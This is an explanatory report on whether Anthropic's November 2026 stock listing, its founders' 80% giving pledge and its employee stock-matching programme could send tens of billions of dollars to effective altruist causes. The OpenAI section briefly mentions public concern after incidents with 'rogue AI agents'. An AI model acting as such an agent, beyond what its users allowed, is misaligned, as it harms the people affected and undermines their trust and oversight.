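# How AI company stock listings could fund effective altruism

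## Effective altruism, the stock listings and the August 2026 forecast

Effective altruism is a philanthropic and intellectual movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good per dollar or hour. It formed around 2010, mainly in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, and has received much of its money from people who made fortunes in technology. In August 2026, two news outlets forecast that stock market listings by AI companies would bring the movement tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has put off its listing until 2027.

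### The movement and its causes

Effective altruism was founded on the idea that charities differ enormously in what they achieve with the same money, so choosing well can matter more than giving generously. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that two former hedge fund analysts started in 2007, tries to measure these differences. It estimates that averting one death through its top recommendations, such as groups that hand out insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria, costs several thousand dollars. Donors who accept such an estimate can use it as a benchmark for every other gift.

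The practice of earning to give applies the same arithmetic to careers. If preventing a death costs $5,000, someone who takes a highly paid job and donates $50,000 each year might prevent ten deaths a year. That may be more than the same person could achieve by working for a charity.

Global health is the best measured of the movement's main causes. The movement took up animal welfare because farmers raise tens of billions of land animals and hundreds of billions of shrimp a year, few donors take an interest in them, and campaigns for larger cages or more humane slaughter cost very little per animal. Other donors work on catastrophic risks, including engineered pandemics, nuclear war and, above all, advanced AI. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The case for it rests on expected value. If a disaster could kill billions of people, even a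 small cut in its probability might outweigh a smaller benefit that is certain. Critics reply that nobody can measure the cut, and that this should worry a movement built on measurement. There is no agreed way to compare providing a bed net, improving a hen's life and reducing extinction risk by a fraction of a percentage point, so money "for effective altruism" can go to very different causes depending on who holds it.

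Before 2026 the movement relied on very few donors. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the institutional money through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It recommended roughly $700 million in grants a year in 2023 and 2024. Twenty billion dollars, the least that "tens of billions" can mean, would equal nearly thirty years of grants at that rate, but only about 3% of the $617 billion that Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, cites as total American giving in 2025.

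### What the two outlets forecast

Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy*, a short newsletter item published on 9 August 2026, forecast that "tens of billions of dollars" from AI-related wealth would reach the movement, years after the collapse of the FTX crypto exchange had nearly discredited it. The item did not name any donor, any company whose shares would supply the money, or the year the money would arrive.

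The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* appeared a day later, with the same total and somewhat more reasoning. It argued that employees and early investors who believe in effective altruism hold shares in AI companies, and that a listing would let them sell. It singled out Anthropic, "whose leadership has deep EA ties". Investors had offered to buy into the company in April at a valuation of $800 billion, and a listing might value it at nearly $1 trillion. The article reasonably said the scale would depend on timing and valuations, but it gave no estimate by donor, cause or year.

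The second article adds little independent support because both outlets relied on the same viral essay, which described AI wealth as the third wave of American philanthropy after the industrial and internet fortunes. Both also used bed nets, eye surgery and shrimp to illustrate the movement. Neither reported how many shares sympathetic people own, how much of that stock they have promised to give away, or how much of the promised giving is likely to go to effective altruist causes. A dollar forecast needs all three figures and a share price, and The Next Web gave figures only for the share price.

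Both articles also oversimplify by centring the story on earning to give, which Semafor presents as what the movement asks of individuals and The Next Web attributes to the shareholders. The movement's career advisers have long told most people to look for useful work first and have recommended earning to give to a minority. An engineer may have joined Anthropic in 2022 because the work seemed important for AI safety, and become rich as a result. Taking the job does not imply a plan to donate, and whether the engineer gives the money away depends on what they have since pledged.

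### What a listing does to a shareholder's wealth

An initial public offering, or IPO, is the first sale of a company's shares to the public on a stock exchange. Before it, an employee can own shares worth millions on paper but have almost no way to turn them into cash. The shares' price comes from the latest private funding round, and the company usually controls when holders may sell and to whom. After the IPO, the shares have a public price every trading day and many possible buyers. The listing mainly makes it easier for holders to sell shares they already own, and it makes them richer only to the extent that the public pays more than private investors did.

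The philanthropic money is in the shares that were not sold in the IPO, which far outnumber those that were. The money raised in an IPO does not go to donors or charities as such. Anthropic stated in its filing that part of the offering was new shares, whose proceeds go to the company, and part was shares sold by existing holders, who keep the proceeds.

Unlike cash, donated shares change in value until somebody sells them, so a charity that expects 10,000 Anthropic shares cannot tell how many salaries or bed nets they will buy. Shareholders who held stock before an IPO also usually face a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell their shares and often may not give them away freely. Canelakes reports that most of Anthropic's earlier holders must wait up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, unless the company's results trigger an earlier release. Many donors will give their shares to a donor-advised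 fund, a charitable account that lets them take the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. The gift to the fund is irrevocable, but a working charity may not receive the money for years.

### From the June filings to the December share price

A company that wants to list in the United States must file an S-1, a registration document describing its business, finances and risks, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It may first submit a confidential draft so that the SEC can begin its review before the filing becomes public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted such a draft but had not yet set the number of shares or the price. OpenAI disclosed its own submission on 8 June, saying that it expected the news to leak, according to a statement quoted in RTTNews' *OpenAI Joins IPO Race With Confidential S-1 Filing*. The companies' latest funding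 rounds at that point valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026).

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, went public ahead of both. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026) dated its Nasdaq debut to 12 June. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), puts the proceeds at about $75 billion, then a record, and the company's value after the first day at $2.1 trillion. Neither August article named SpaceX as a source of effective altruist money. Its listing is relevant here mainly because it showed that the public market would absorb an offering of that size.

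Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October. On 18 November it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above its marketed range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion. The company later reported final totals of 1.127 billion shares and about $93.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The final share count is exactly 15% above the original, which suggests that the underwriting banks fully exercised their option, described on the cover of the S-1, to buy additional shares at the offer price.

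Trading opened at $111.50 on 19 November, and the price then fell for most of a week. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) records a low of $73.85 in the week of 23 November, 11% below the offering price. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, had each sold about $280 million of stock, and that these sales had cooled investors' enthusiasm. The price then recovered sharply. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026), a Chinese market bulletin, reports a gain of 8.3% at the record close of 3 December, which implies a price of about $121, up from $111.78 the previous day.

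| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Value of a gift of 10,000 shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $830,000 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $971,700 |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | $889,100 |
| 23 November, close | $87.64 | $876,400 |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | $738,500 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1,064,500 |
| 2 December, close | $111.78 | $1,117,800 |
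| 3 December, close | about $121 | about $1.21 million |

The same gift of Anthropic shares gained more than 60% in value between the late November low and the close on 3 December, so any dollar total for Anthropic-related giving needs a date. The August forecast was too cautious about Anthropic's valuation. The Next Web assumed the company was worth nearly $1 trillion, but at $121 a share it is worth about $2.2 trillion, including shares that could still be issued. Further swings are likely. Nasdaq names the new members of its Nasdaq-100 index on 11 December, and JPMorgan expects funds to buy $12.7 billion of Anthropic stock if the company is added, according to ABC Bourse. Few of the pledged shares can be sold before the lock-ups end.

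### OpenAI's postponed listing

The Next Web's forecast also counted on OpenAI, and that part remains untested. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview on 11 September. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public", given public concern about AI safety after a string of incidents with rogue AI agents. Safety may not have been the only consideration. The New York Times had reported in June that the company was leaning towards a delay, as SpaceX's share price fell after its initial jump.

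Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a conference in Napa on 4 November that the company expected to be ready to list in 2027. The most recent account, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), from 1 December, places the listing in the first half of that year. OpenAI is meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at no less than $1.4 trillion, but it lowered both targets when investors showed less interest than it expected. If OpenAI lists in the spring with the usual six-month lock-up, its shareholders will have little to give from public stock before late 2027.

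### Why the forecast rests on Anthropic

Anthropic's first outside investors came from effective altruism circles, according to *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger*, a New York Times report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. More than twenty venture capital firms turned the company down when it was new, according to Anjney Midha, an Anthropic investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on catastrophic risk, led the first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. No conventional venture firm led a round until Spark Capital did in 2023.

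The earliest investors paid the lowest price. Anthropic has since raised more than $130 billion from roughly 300 investors, and each issue of new shares reduced the first investors' percentage stake. Even so, 0.1% of the company was worth $1.5 billion at the offer price.

The founders and staff are a second connection. Dario Amodei was an early signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge, whose members promise to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. The first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, appointed in 2023, included Zach Robinson, who went on to run the Centre for Effective Altruism. The trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's board and has no financial stake in the company.

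OpenAI once had comparable links. Open Philanthropy promised it $30 million in 2017, when it was still a nonprofit, and Karnofsky took a board seat. The relationship soured in November 2023, when Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors with ties to the movement, voted with others to remove Altman. Altman returned within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Nobody has documented a concentration of effective altruists among OpenAI's shareholders like the one at Anthropic, though OpenAI's early staff may include generous donors.

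Anthropic's leaders do not embrace the effective altruist label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the terminology and thought it somewhat outdated. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and presents its trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Effective altruists would recognise these concerns, but the cover pages do not mention any link between the movement and the company.

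A founder can reject the effective altruism label and still fund the same charities, so the disavowals do not refute the forecast. They do make a person's past associations a weaker guide to that person's future grants. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they intend to give 80% of their shares in the company to philanthropic causes, a far broader category than effective altruism. Founders often hold on to stock to keep their voting power, but these co-founders could give away most of their wealth and still keep theirs. A company they control owns a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and has no economic value.

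## What Anthropic's founders and early investors have promised

The largest promise of Anthropic stock comes from the seven co-founders who left OpenAI to start the company: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Each has pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropic causes. At the offer price, those shares were worth about $112 billion, more than five times the $20 billion needed to meet the August forecast of "tens of billions". But the founders can withdraw their pledges at any time, and they have not said who will receive the money.

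### The pledge and its legal status

Dario Amodei gave his reasons in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks of AI. He noted that John D. Rockefeller's fortune equalled about 2% of US economic output in the Gilded Age, and thought AI could push personal fortunes into the trillions of dollars. He warned about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Amodei argued that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences, and he supported progressive taxation as well as private giving.

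That is an argument for giving money away, but not for choosing any particular cause, such as animal welfare or AI safety. Someone who accepts it might pay to retrain American workers or send cash to poor families abroad.

Anthropic repeated the promise in its S-1, where it said each founder had pledged "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropic causes". It also warned investors that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Canelakes reports, that they are not legally binding, and that the timing, amounts and recipients are undecided. American courts have sometimes enforced a promise to a named charity, especially when the charity had already spent money in reliance on it. A charity is unlikely to have such a claim here because the pledge names no recipient.

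The wording also lets founders keep the promise in very different ways. According to Sataua, they could give to working charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other philanthropic vehicles. A founder who moved 80% of their stock into a family foundation could fairly claim to have kept the pledge that day, before any working charity had received anything. US tax law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year but sets no annual minimum for donor-advised funds.

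The pledge also does not set a date for measuring the 80%. A founder who sold half of their stock for personal use and then gave away 80% of the rest would donate only 40% of the original holding. Nothing suggests that any of the seven plans to do this, but an enforceable contract would have ruled it out.

The promise, as Anthropic describes it, does not cover Benjamin Mann, who has worked at the company since the beginning and is often called a co-founder. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that the S-1 does not include Mann when it refers to "co-founders" and does not disclose his stake.

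### What the pledged shares are worth

The seven founders each own about 1.4% of the company, or roughly 10% together. Lichtenberg's figures for their holdings, as of 30 September, come from the ownership table in the S-1.

| Founder | Role at Anthropic | Shares (millions) | 80% of the shares at $83 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 244.2 | $16.2 billion |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | 242.9 | $16.1 billion |
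| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 242.4 | $16.1 billion |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 242.3 | $16.1 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 241.4 | $16.0 billion |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 240.6 | $16.0 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 231.8 | $15.4 billion |
| Total | | 1,685.5 | $111.9 billion |

The calculation is 1.69 billion shares × 80% × $83, or about $112 billion. In October, before the offering had a price, Sataua valued the same promise at $79.4 billion. Sataua used the same share count, so the whole difference of about $32.5 billion comes from the price.

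The October figure used $58.90 a share, the split-adjusted price from Anthropic's last private funding round. In that round, between May and June, the company sold preferred stock at $589.01 a share. On 17 September it split its common stock ten for one, so each preferred share now converts into ten common shares. Lichtenberg notes that the comparison is rough because preferred stock carries rights that the founders' common shares lack.

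Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the pledged shares by about $1.35 billion. They were worth just under $100 billion at the late November low of $73.85 and about $163 billion at the 3 December close of about $121.

The count is slightly too high. It includes about 2.2 million stock options per founder, and a founder must pay an exercise price to turn each option into a share. The ownership table does not list that price. The count also includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky. Together the founders' options and soon-to-vest stock units make up little more than 1% of the total, so a correction would barely change the $112 billion.

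The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). That was about 1.4% of their holdings and brought in roughly $1.9 billion at the offer price. Most of their remaining shares are under lock-up until some point in 2027.

### Giving away shares without giving up control

People who give away shares usually give up the votes attached to them. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares. The next year Facebook proposed a new class of non-voting stock that would have let Zuckerberg give away most of his wealth and keep control of the company. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017.

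Before its listing, Anthropic separated the founders' votes from their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together can never hold more than 49.9% of the total vote. A special Class F share holds the other 50.1%, which new stock cannot dilute. That share belongs to the Founder LLC, whose members are the seven founders.

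A founder stays a member of the Founder LLC by keeping at least 2% of the Class A shares they held at the IPO. For a typical founder, that minimum is fewer than five million shares, worth about $400 million at the offer price. A founder who gave away 80% of their shares would still own ten times the minimum.

The founders' control has limits, but none depends on how much they give away. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to cast the Class F vote, it is split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The Class F share disappears if the LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust also keeps its power to elect a majority of the board through a separate Class T share. The trust's current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, used to be a managing director of GiveWell, but the trust has no say in where the founders send their own money.

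Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. If so, a founder who gives away 80% would lose almost no power. Keeping control is one of the usual reasons billionaires break such promises, but it is much weaker here and gives the founders little excuse for delay.

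### What the founders have supported so far

Dario Amodei has the longest documented record of giving. Besides making an early Giving What We Can pledge, he has placed 4.6 million Anthropic shares in donor-advised funds, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth about $380 million at the offer price. Amodei no longer owns these shares, although he still votes them under proxy agreements. The gift equals a little over 2% of what he has promised, and it does not show which charities will benefit. In his January essay, he credits the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV, with saving tens of millions of lives, so he evidently admires large-scale global health work.

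Kaplan's interest goes back to the same period of Amodei's life. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, retells a story that Kaplan told at a Hertz Foundation event in April 2025. As doctoral students, he and Amodei shared a car to a fellowship event and spent the ride discussing how to investigate "what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good", which is almost word for word the central question of effective altruism. But they were students with no money, and Kaplan told the story as a joke about how much "largesse" they had to distribute.

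The evidence on Daniela Amodei is mixed. She is married to a co-founder of GiveWell but has distanced herself from the movement's terminology. Less is publicly known about Brown, Clark, McCandlish and Olah. Clark and Olah have both discussed their work on AI on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers charity. Those interviews show that they know people in the movement, but not where either man will send $16 billion.

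The clearest recent sign of a founder's plans points away from effective altruism. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's debut, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that one of the founders would make a large gift to Trump Accounts in the coming weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026). Trump Accounts are investment accounts that Congress created for American children in 2025. Bessent did not name the donor or give the amount, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026). By early December there was no public sign of a completed gift, so the claim still rested on Bessent's account.

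Such a gift would give ordinary families a share of AI profits, which fits Amodei's argument about concentrated wealth but is a poor match for effective altruism. Michael Dell, the computer entrepreneur, and his wife, Susan, promised $6.25 billion to the same programme in 2025, enough to give 25 million children $250 each. At that rate, $5,000 would help twenty American children a little, while GiveWell's estimates suggest that the same sum could prevent a death in a poor country. Either use of the money would count equally towards the founders' pledge.

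The founders hold similar stakes, so each controls roughly a seventh of the promised money. Each founder's personal views therefore matter about as much as any other's. Two founders committed to effective altruist causes could together supply more than $30 billion, even if the other five gave everything to universities and hospitals.

### How billionaires have kept earlier promises

The best comparison is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Signers promise to give away more than half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The promise is moral rather than legal, like that of Anthropic's founders.

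The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group in Washington, has twice compared signers' fortunes on the Forbes lists with their promises. Its *Gilded Giving 2020* looked at 62 living American signers who had been billionaires in 2010. Over the decade, they made money much faster than they gave it away, and their combined wealth nearly doubled after adjusting for inflation, from $376 billion to $734 billion.

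The institute's *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) followed the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in the first year. Thirty-two were still billionaires, and their wealth had grown by 166% after inflation. The researchers found only one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, who had given away enough to meet the promise. Eight of the 22 signers who had died had met it. Of the about $206 billion in gifts the researchers traced from the original group, roughly 80% had gone to private foundations, which may hold the money for decades.

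These results are discouraging, but they do not show that most signers have broken their word. A living signer can still keep the promise in a will, and a rising stock market can increase a fortune faster than even a generous donor gives it away. The Giving Pledge's staff called the 2025 report misleading and said it relied on incomplete data. Signers who have died provide the fairest test because they have no time left, and little more than a third of them kept the pledge. However, 22 people are a small sample, and some of those who fell short still gave away large sums.

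Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, similarly told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects donors from AI companies to give faster, because they see both great danger and great promise in AI. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, also expects younger donors to give sooner. Daffy provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's employees, so Nash has a commercial interest in that prediction.

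There are firmer reasons to expect better from Anthropic's founders. They can give without losing control of the company, at least one of them has started giving, and two were thinking about effective giving long before they were rich. Someone who believes the next few years will decide how AI turns out also has a strong reason to give soon rather than leave the money in a will. MacKenzie Scott has shown that billions can be given away quickly. She received a large Amazon stake in her divorce, signed the Giving Pledge in 2019, and had given away more than $26 billion by the end of 2025, largely in unrestricted grants to existing charities.

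The main reason for doubt is the size of the task. "Deploying philanthropic capital is hard," Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard. Giving away $112 billion over ten years would mean giving about $11 billion a year. The Gates Foundation, which has a large staff and 25 years of experience, has a 2026 budget of about $9 billion. Each founder would need to give $1.6 billion a year, more than twice what Open Philanthropy recommended annually in 2023 and 2024, while also helping to run one of the world's most valuable companies.

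A rising stock price could also make it attractive to delay giving. A founder who gives away 5% of their stock each year while its price rises by 10% ends each year about 4.5% richer. That founder could sincerely argue that waiting will allow larger gifts later, and many signers of the Giving Pledge have in effect done the same. The pledge has no deadline that would rule this out.

Given this record, the founders will probably give away very large sums, but it would be unwise to count on charities receiving the full 80% within a decade. The first good test of the founders' promises will come when the lock-up ends and they can transfer most of their shares.

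### Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn

Some of Anthropic's early investors have much closer ties to effective altruism than its founders do. Two of them, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times, according to Pollard. US law bars a nonprofit from paying its profits to the people who control it, so the couple cannot simply change their minds and keep the gains. Their stake is therefore a more secure source of charitable money than anything the founders still own.

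It is also more likely to reach effective altruist causes. The couple signed the Giving Pledge in 2010 and have financed most of the more than $8 billion in grants that Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. But Pollard does not give the size of the stake. The spokesperson also did not name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot look up its tax filings to see whether it still holds the shares or what it plans to do with them.

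Jaan Tallinn's stake is equally hard to measure. He led the first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million from all investors together, but his present holding depends on how much of that he contributed, what price he paid, how far later rounds diluted him, and whether he has bought or sold shares since. US securities rules generally require a company's filing to list its directors, top executives, selling stockholders and owners of more than 5% of a voting class, so an investor outside these groups can own a stake worth many billions of dollars without appearing in it.

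Tallinn is not known to have made a pledge covering his Anthropic shares or to have transferred them to a charity. He does have a record of keeping another promise, made in 2020, to donate a minimum amount each year for five years. He later tied that amount to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. According to his published overview for 2023, his donations funded $44 million in grants that year, against a commitment of $23.8 million. Much of his giving goes to work on catastrophic risks from AI, so AI safety groups are among the most likely recipients if he donates his Anthropic stock.

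The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also invested early, but its bankruptcy estate has since sold its shares. Of the remaining early investors, Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn have the best-documented ties to the movement. Based on the public record, their combined stake could be anything from a minor addition to the founders' pledge to one of the largest sources of effective altruist money.

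## How Anthropic matches its employees' donations of stock

Anthropic matches stock that its employees pledge to charity. For employees who joined by 2024, it adds three shares for every share they pledge, on up to half of their stock. For later hires, it adds one share for every share pledged, on up to a quarter of their stock. The seven co-founders get no match. Canelakes reports that TechCrunch, a technology news site, estimated on the day of the listing that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the company would add about $53 billion. The total is less than the founders have promised, but employees would find it much harder than the founders to back out.

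### From a pledge to a charitable account

Anthropic matches donated stock with stock, up to a percentage of each person's holding, so the match has no dollar limit and its value rises with the share price. Employers that match donations usually do so in cash and set a low limit. Microsoft, one of the more generous, gives at most $15,000 a year per US employee.

Anthropic pays its staff partly in equity, which they earn over several years. Under the early programme, new employees could choose how much of it to pledge. Many therefore decided when the stock was worth a small fraction of its current price and they could not sell it. Anthropic matches gifts to organisations that qualify as charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. These charities may not support candidates for office.

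The pledge appears to bind employees as soon as they make it, well before they transfer any shares. A founder who had second thoughts could redirect the money, but one employee who pledged half of their stock has described the commitment as legally binding. That employee later thought that pledging so much might have been a mistake, because political donations could do more good than charitable ones.

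The employee then transfers the pledged shares, usually to a donor-advised fund. This transfer makes the gift irrevocable. Pollard reports that Anthropic makes its matching donation in Class N common stock. According to the company's S-1, these shares carry the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public buys, but almost no votes. They generally convert to Class A shares when the holder sells them to an outsider. A charity therefore loses no money by receiving Class N stock instead of Class A.

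Most of the pledged stock had not reached donor-advised funds by the spring of 2026. Around that time, Anthropic arranged a sale for its staff in which employees reportedly sold about $5 billion of stock for themselves, while their donor-advised funds could sell only about $250 million. Most participants can now move the rest only when the lock-up allows it.

### What the two sets of terms are worth

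Anthropic cut its match from 3:1 to 1:1 and also halved the proportion of stock it would match, so the terms changed by more than the ratio alone suggests. The table compares two employees who each hold 100,000 shares, valued at the $83 offer price, and pledge the most that Anthropic will match.

| | Joined by 2024 | Joined later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares held | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Shares pledged | 50,000 | 25,000 |
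| Shares Anthropic adds | 150,000 | 25,000 |
| Shares that go to charity | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Value to charity | $16.6 million | $4.15 million |
| Value the employee keeps | $4.15 million | $6.2 million |

Including Anthropic's match, the early employee's donation gives charity four times as much as the later employee's, and twice the value of all the early employee's stock. Anthropic contributes about $12.5 million to match the early employee's donation, six times the roughly $2.1 million it contributes for the later employee.

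Under the early terms, an employee gives up $1 of stock, before tax, and charity receives $4. Someone with only a mild interest in philanthropy might accept that offer, so a pledge is weak evidence that the donor holds effective altruist views.

Anthropic doesn't match donations above the cap, so if the later employee gave away another 25,000 shares, charity would receive only those 25,000. Some staff still intend to give more. The employee who described the pledge as binding also expects to donate most of the other half, but that is a personal intention, like the founders' pledge.

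### Why Anthropic cut the match for newer staff

By 2022, Anthropic's job advertisements offered the 3-for-1 match on up to half of an equity grant. By January 2025, its careers page offered new recruits a 1-for-1 match on up to a quarter of a grant. People who had already pledged under the earlier terms kept them. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) also describes the 3-for-1 match as a programme for early hires.

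Anthropic does not appear to have explained the change publicly, but a likely reason is cost. Under the old terms, an employee with $1 million of stock could oblige the company to donate another $1.5 million, more than the stock grant itself. Under the new terms, the same employee can get at most $250,000 in matching donations.

That exposure mattered more as the company grew. In January 2025, Anthropic was negotiating a funding round at a valuation of about $60 billion and was about to hire thousands of people. In 2022, when it was a small laboratory trying to attract altruistic researchers, it had good reason to offer them an unusual charitable benefit. By 2025, its stock alone was enough to attract many candidates.

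Excluding the founders saved other shareholders far more. If the seven had been able to pledge half of their 1.69 billion shares at 3-for-1, Anthropic would have owed charities about 2.5 billion new shares, worth $210 billion at the offer price, or roughly a seventh of the company.

### How much employees have pledged

Anthropic says that roughly half of its employees take part in donation matching, according to Olson. That would be about 2,650 of its 5,300 employees. The figure doesn't measure how much each has pledged.

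The best guide to the amount is the number of shares Anthropic has set aside. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in its S-1, the company disclosed a reserve of more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch based its estimate on that reserve.

The stock traded at roughly $95 a share early on its first day. At that price, 550 million shares are worth $52.3 billion. TechCrunch's figure of $53 billion corresponds to about 558 million shares, which fits "more than 550 million", and its figure of $23 billion for the employees' own pledges corresponds to about 242 million.

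Dividing $53 billion by $23 billion gives an average match of about 2.3 company shares for each pledged share. Since every matched share earns either three or one, the average reveals the mix. If *p* is the proportion of pledged stock that earns the 3-for-1 rate, then:

3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 2.3

so 2*p* = 1.3, and *p* = 0.65. TechCrunch's estimate therefore implies that about 65% of the pledged stock earns the higher rate. Because both dollar figures are rounded, anything from about 62% to 69% would fit.

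The 65% is calculated from TechCrunch's estimate, so it cannot confirm that estimate. The amount employees have pledged cannot be calculated from the reserve alone, because the same number of matching shares could come from a small amount of stock matched 3-for-1 or a larger amount matched 1-for-1. The next table shows how the amount pledged changes with the mix of matching rates, using 550 million reserved shares and a price of $95 per share.

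| Pledged stock at the 3-for-1 rate | Employees' shares (millions) | Value of employees' shares | Value including the match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 183 | $17.4 billion | $69.7 billion |
| 80% | 212 | $20.1 billion | $72.3 billion |
| 65% | 239 | $22.7 billion | $75.0 billion |
| 50% | 275 | $26.1 billion | $78.4 billion |

The employees' part could plausibly be several billion dollars higher or lower than $23 billion. The combined total is less uncertain because the company's shares make up most of it and their number is known.

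A mix weighted towards early staff is plausible. Anthropic had only around a thousand employees at the end of 2024, but they generally received larger stakes than later recruits and could pledge twice the proportion of their stock with a match. If 65% is right, perhaps a fifth of the current workforce, together with early employees who have since left, pledged about two-thirds of the stock. Very few participants' pledges are therefore close to the average of about 90,000 shares per current participant, worth $7.6 million at the offer price.

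Fortune (2026) reported in January, when investors were discussing a valuation of $350 billion, that employees had committed shares that could be worth billions. At that valuation, 242 million shares would have been worth roughly $5 billion. A rising share price could therefore account for most of the increase in the value of the committed shares since then, without a large increase in the number of shares committed.

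The share price remains the largest uncertainty. TechCrunch's figures imply about 800 million shares, including the match. Those shares were worth $66 billion at the offer price and about $97 billion at the 3 December close of about $121. The number of shares could also rise if employees have made new pledges since September, or fall if the reserve covers stock that employees have not yet earned and some of them leave.

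### What the match costs other shareholders

Anthropic can fund the match by issuing new shares instead of spending cash. Its other shareholders bear the cost through dilution, as each existing share comes to represent a slightly smaller part of the company. The $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price implied about 18 billion fully diluted shares, so the 550 million reserved shares amount to about 3%. A 3% dilution costs the owner of 10,000 shares, worth $830,000 at the offer price, about $25,000.

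How much of that cost shareholders bear depends partly on when they got their shares. Anthropic disclosed the reserve before the IPO, so buyers in the offering could factor it into the price they paid. Earlier investors and employees, including staff who pledged nothing, had less opportunity to do so. The founders' stakes shrink in the same proportion as everyone else's, though their special voting share protects their control.

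The match also reduces reported profit. When a company gives shares to charity, it records their value as an expense even though it spends no cash. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, published by the technology publication The Information, that Anthropic recorded about $540 million of this expense in 2025 and more than $660 million between October 2025 and March 2026. Both figures include the last three months of 2025, so they can't be added together. The expense was rising fast, since it was higher in those six months than in all of 2025.

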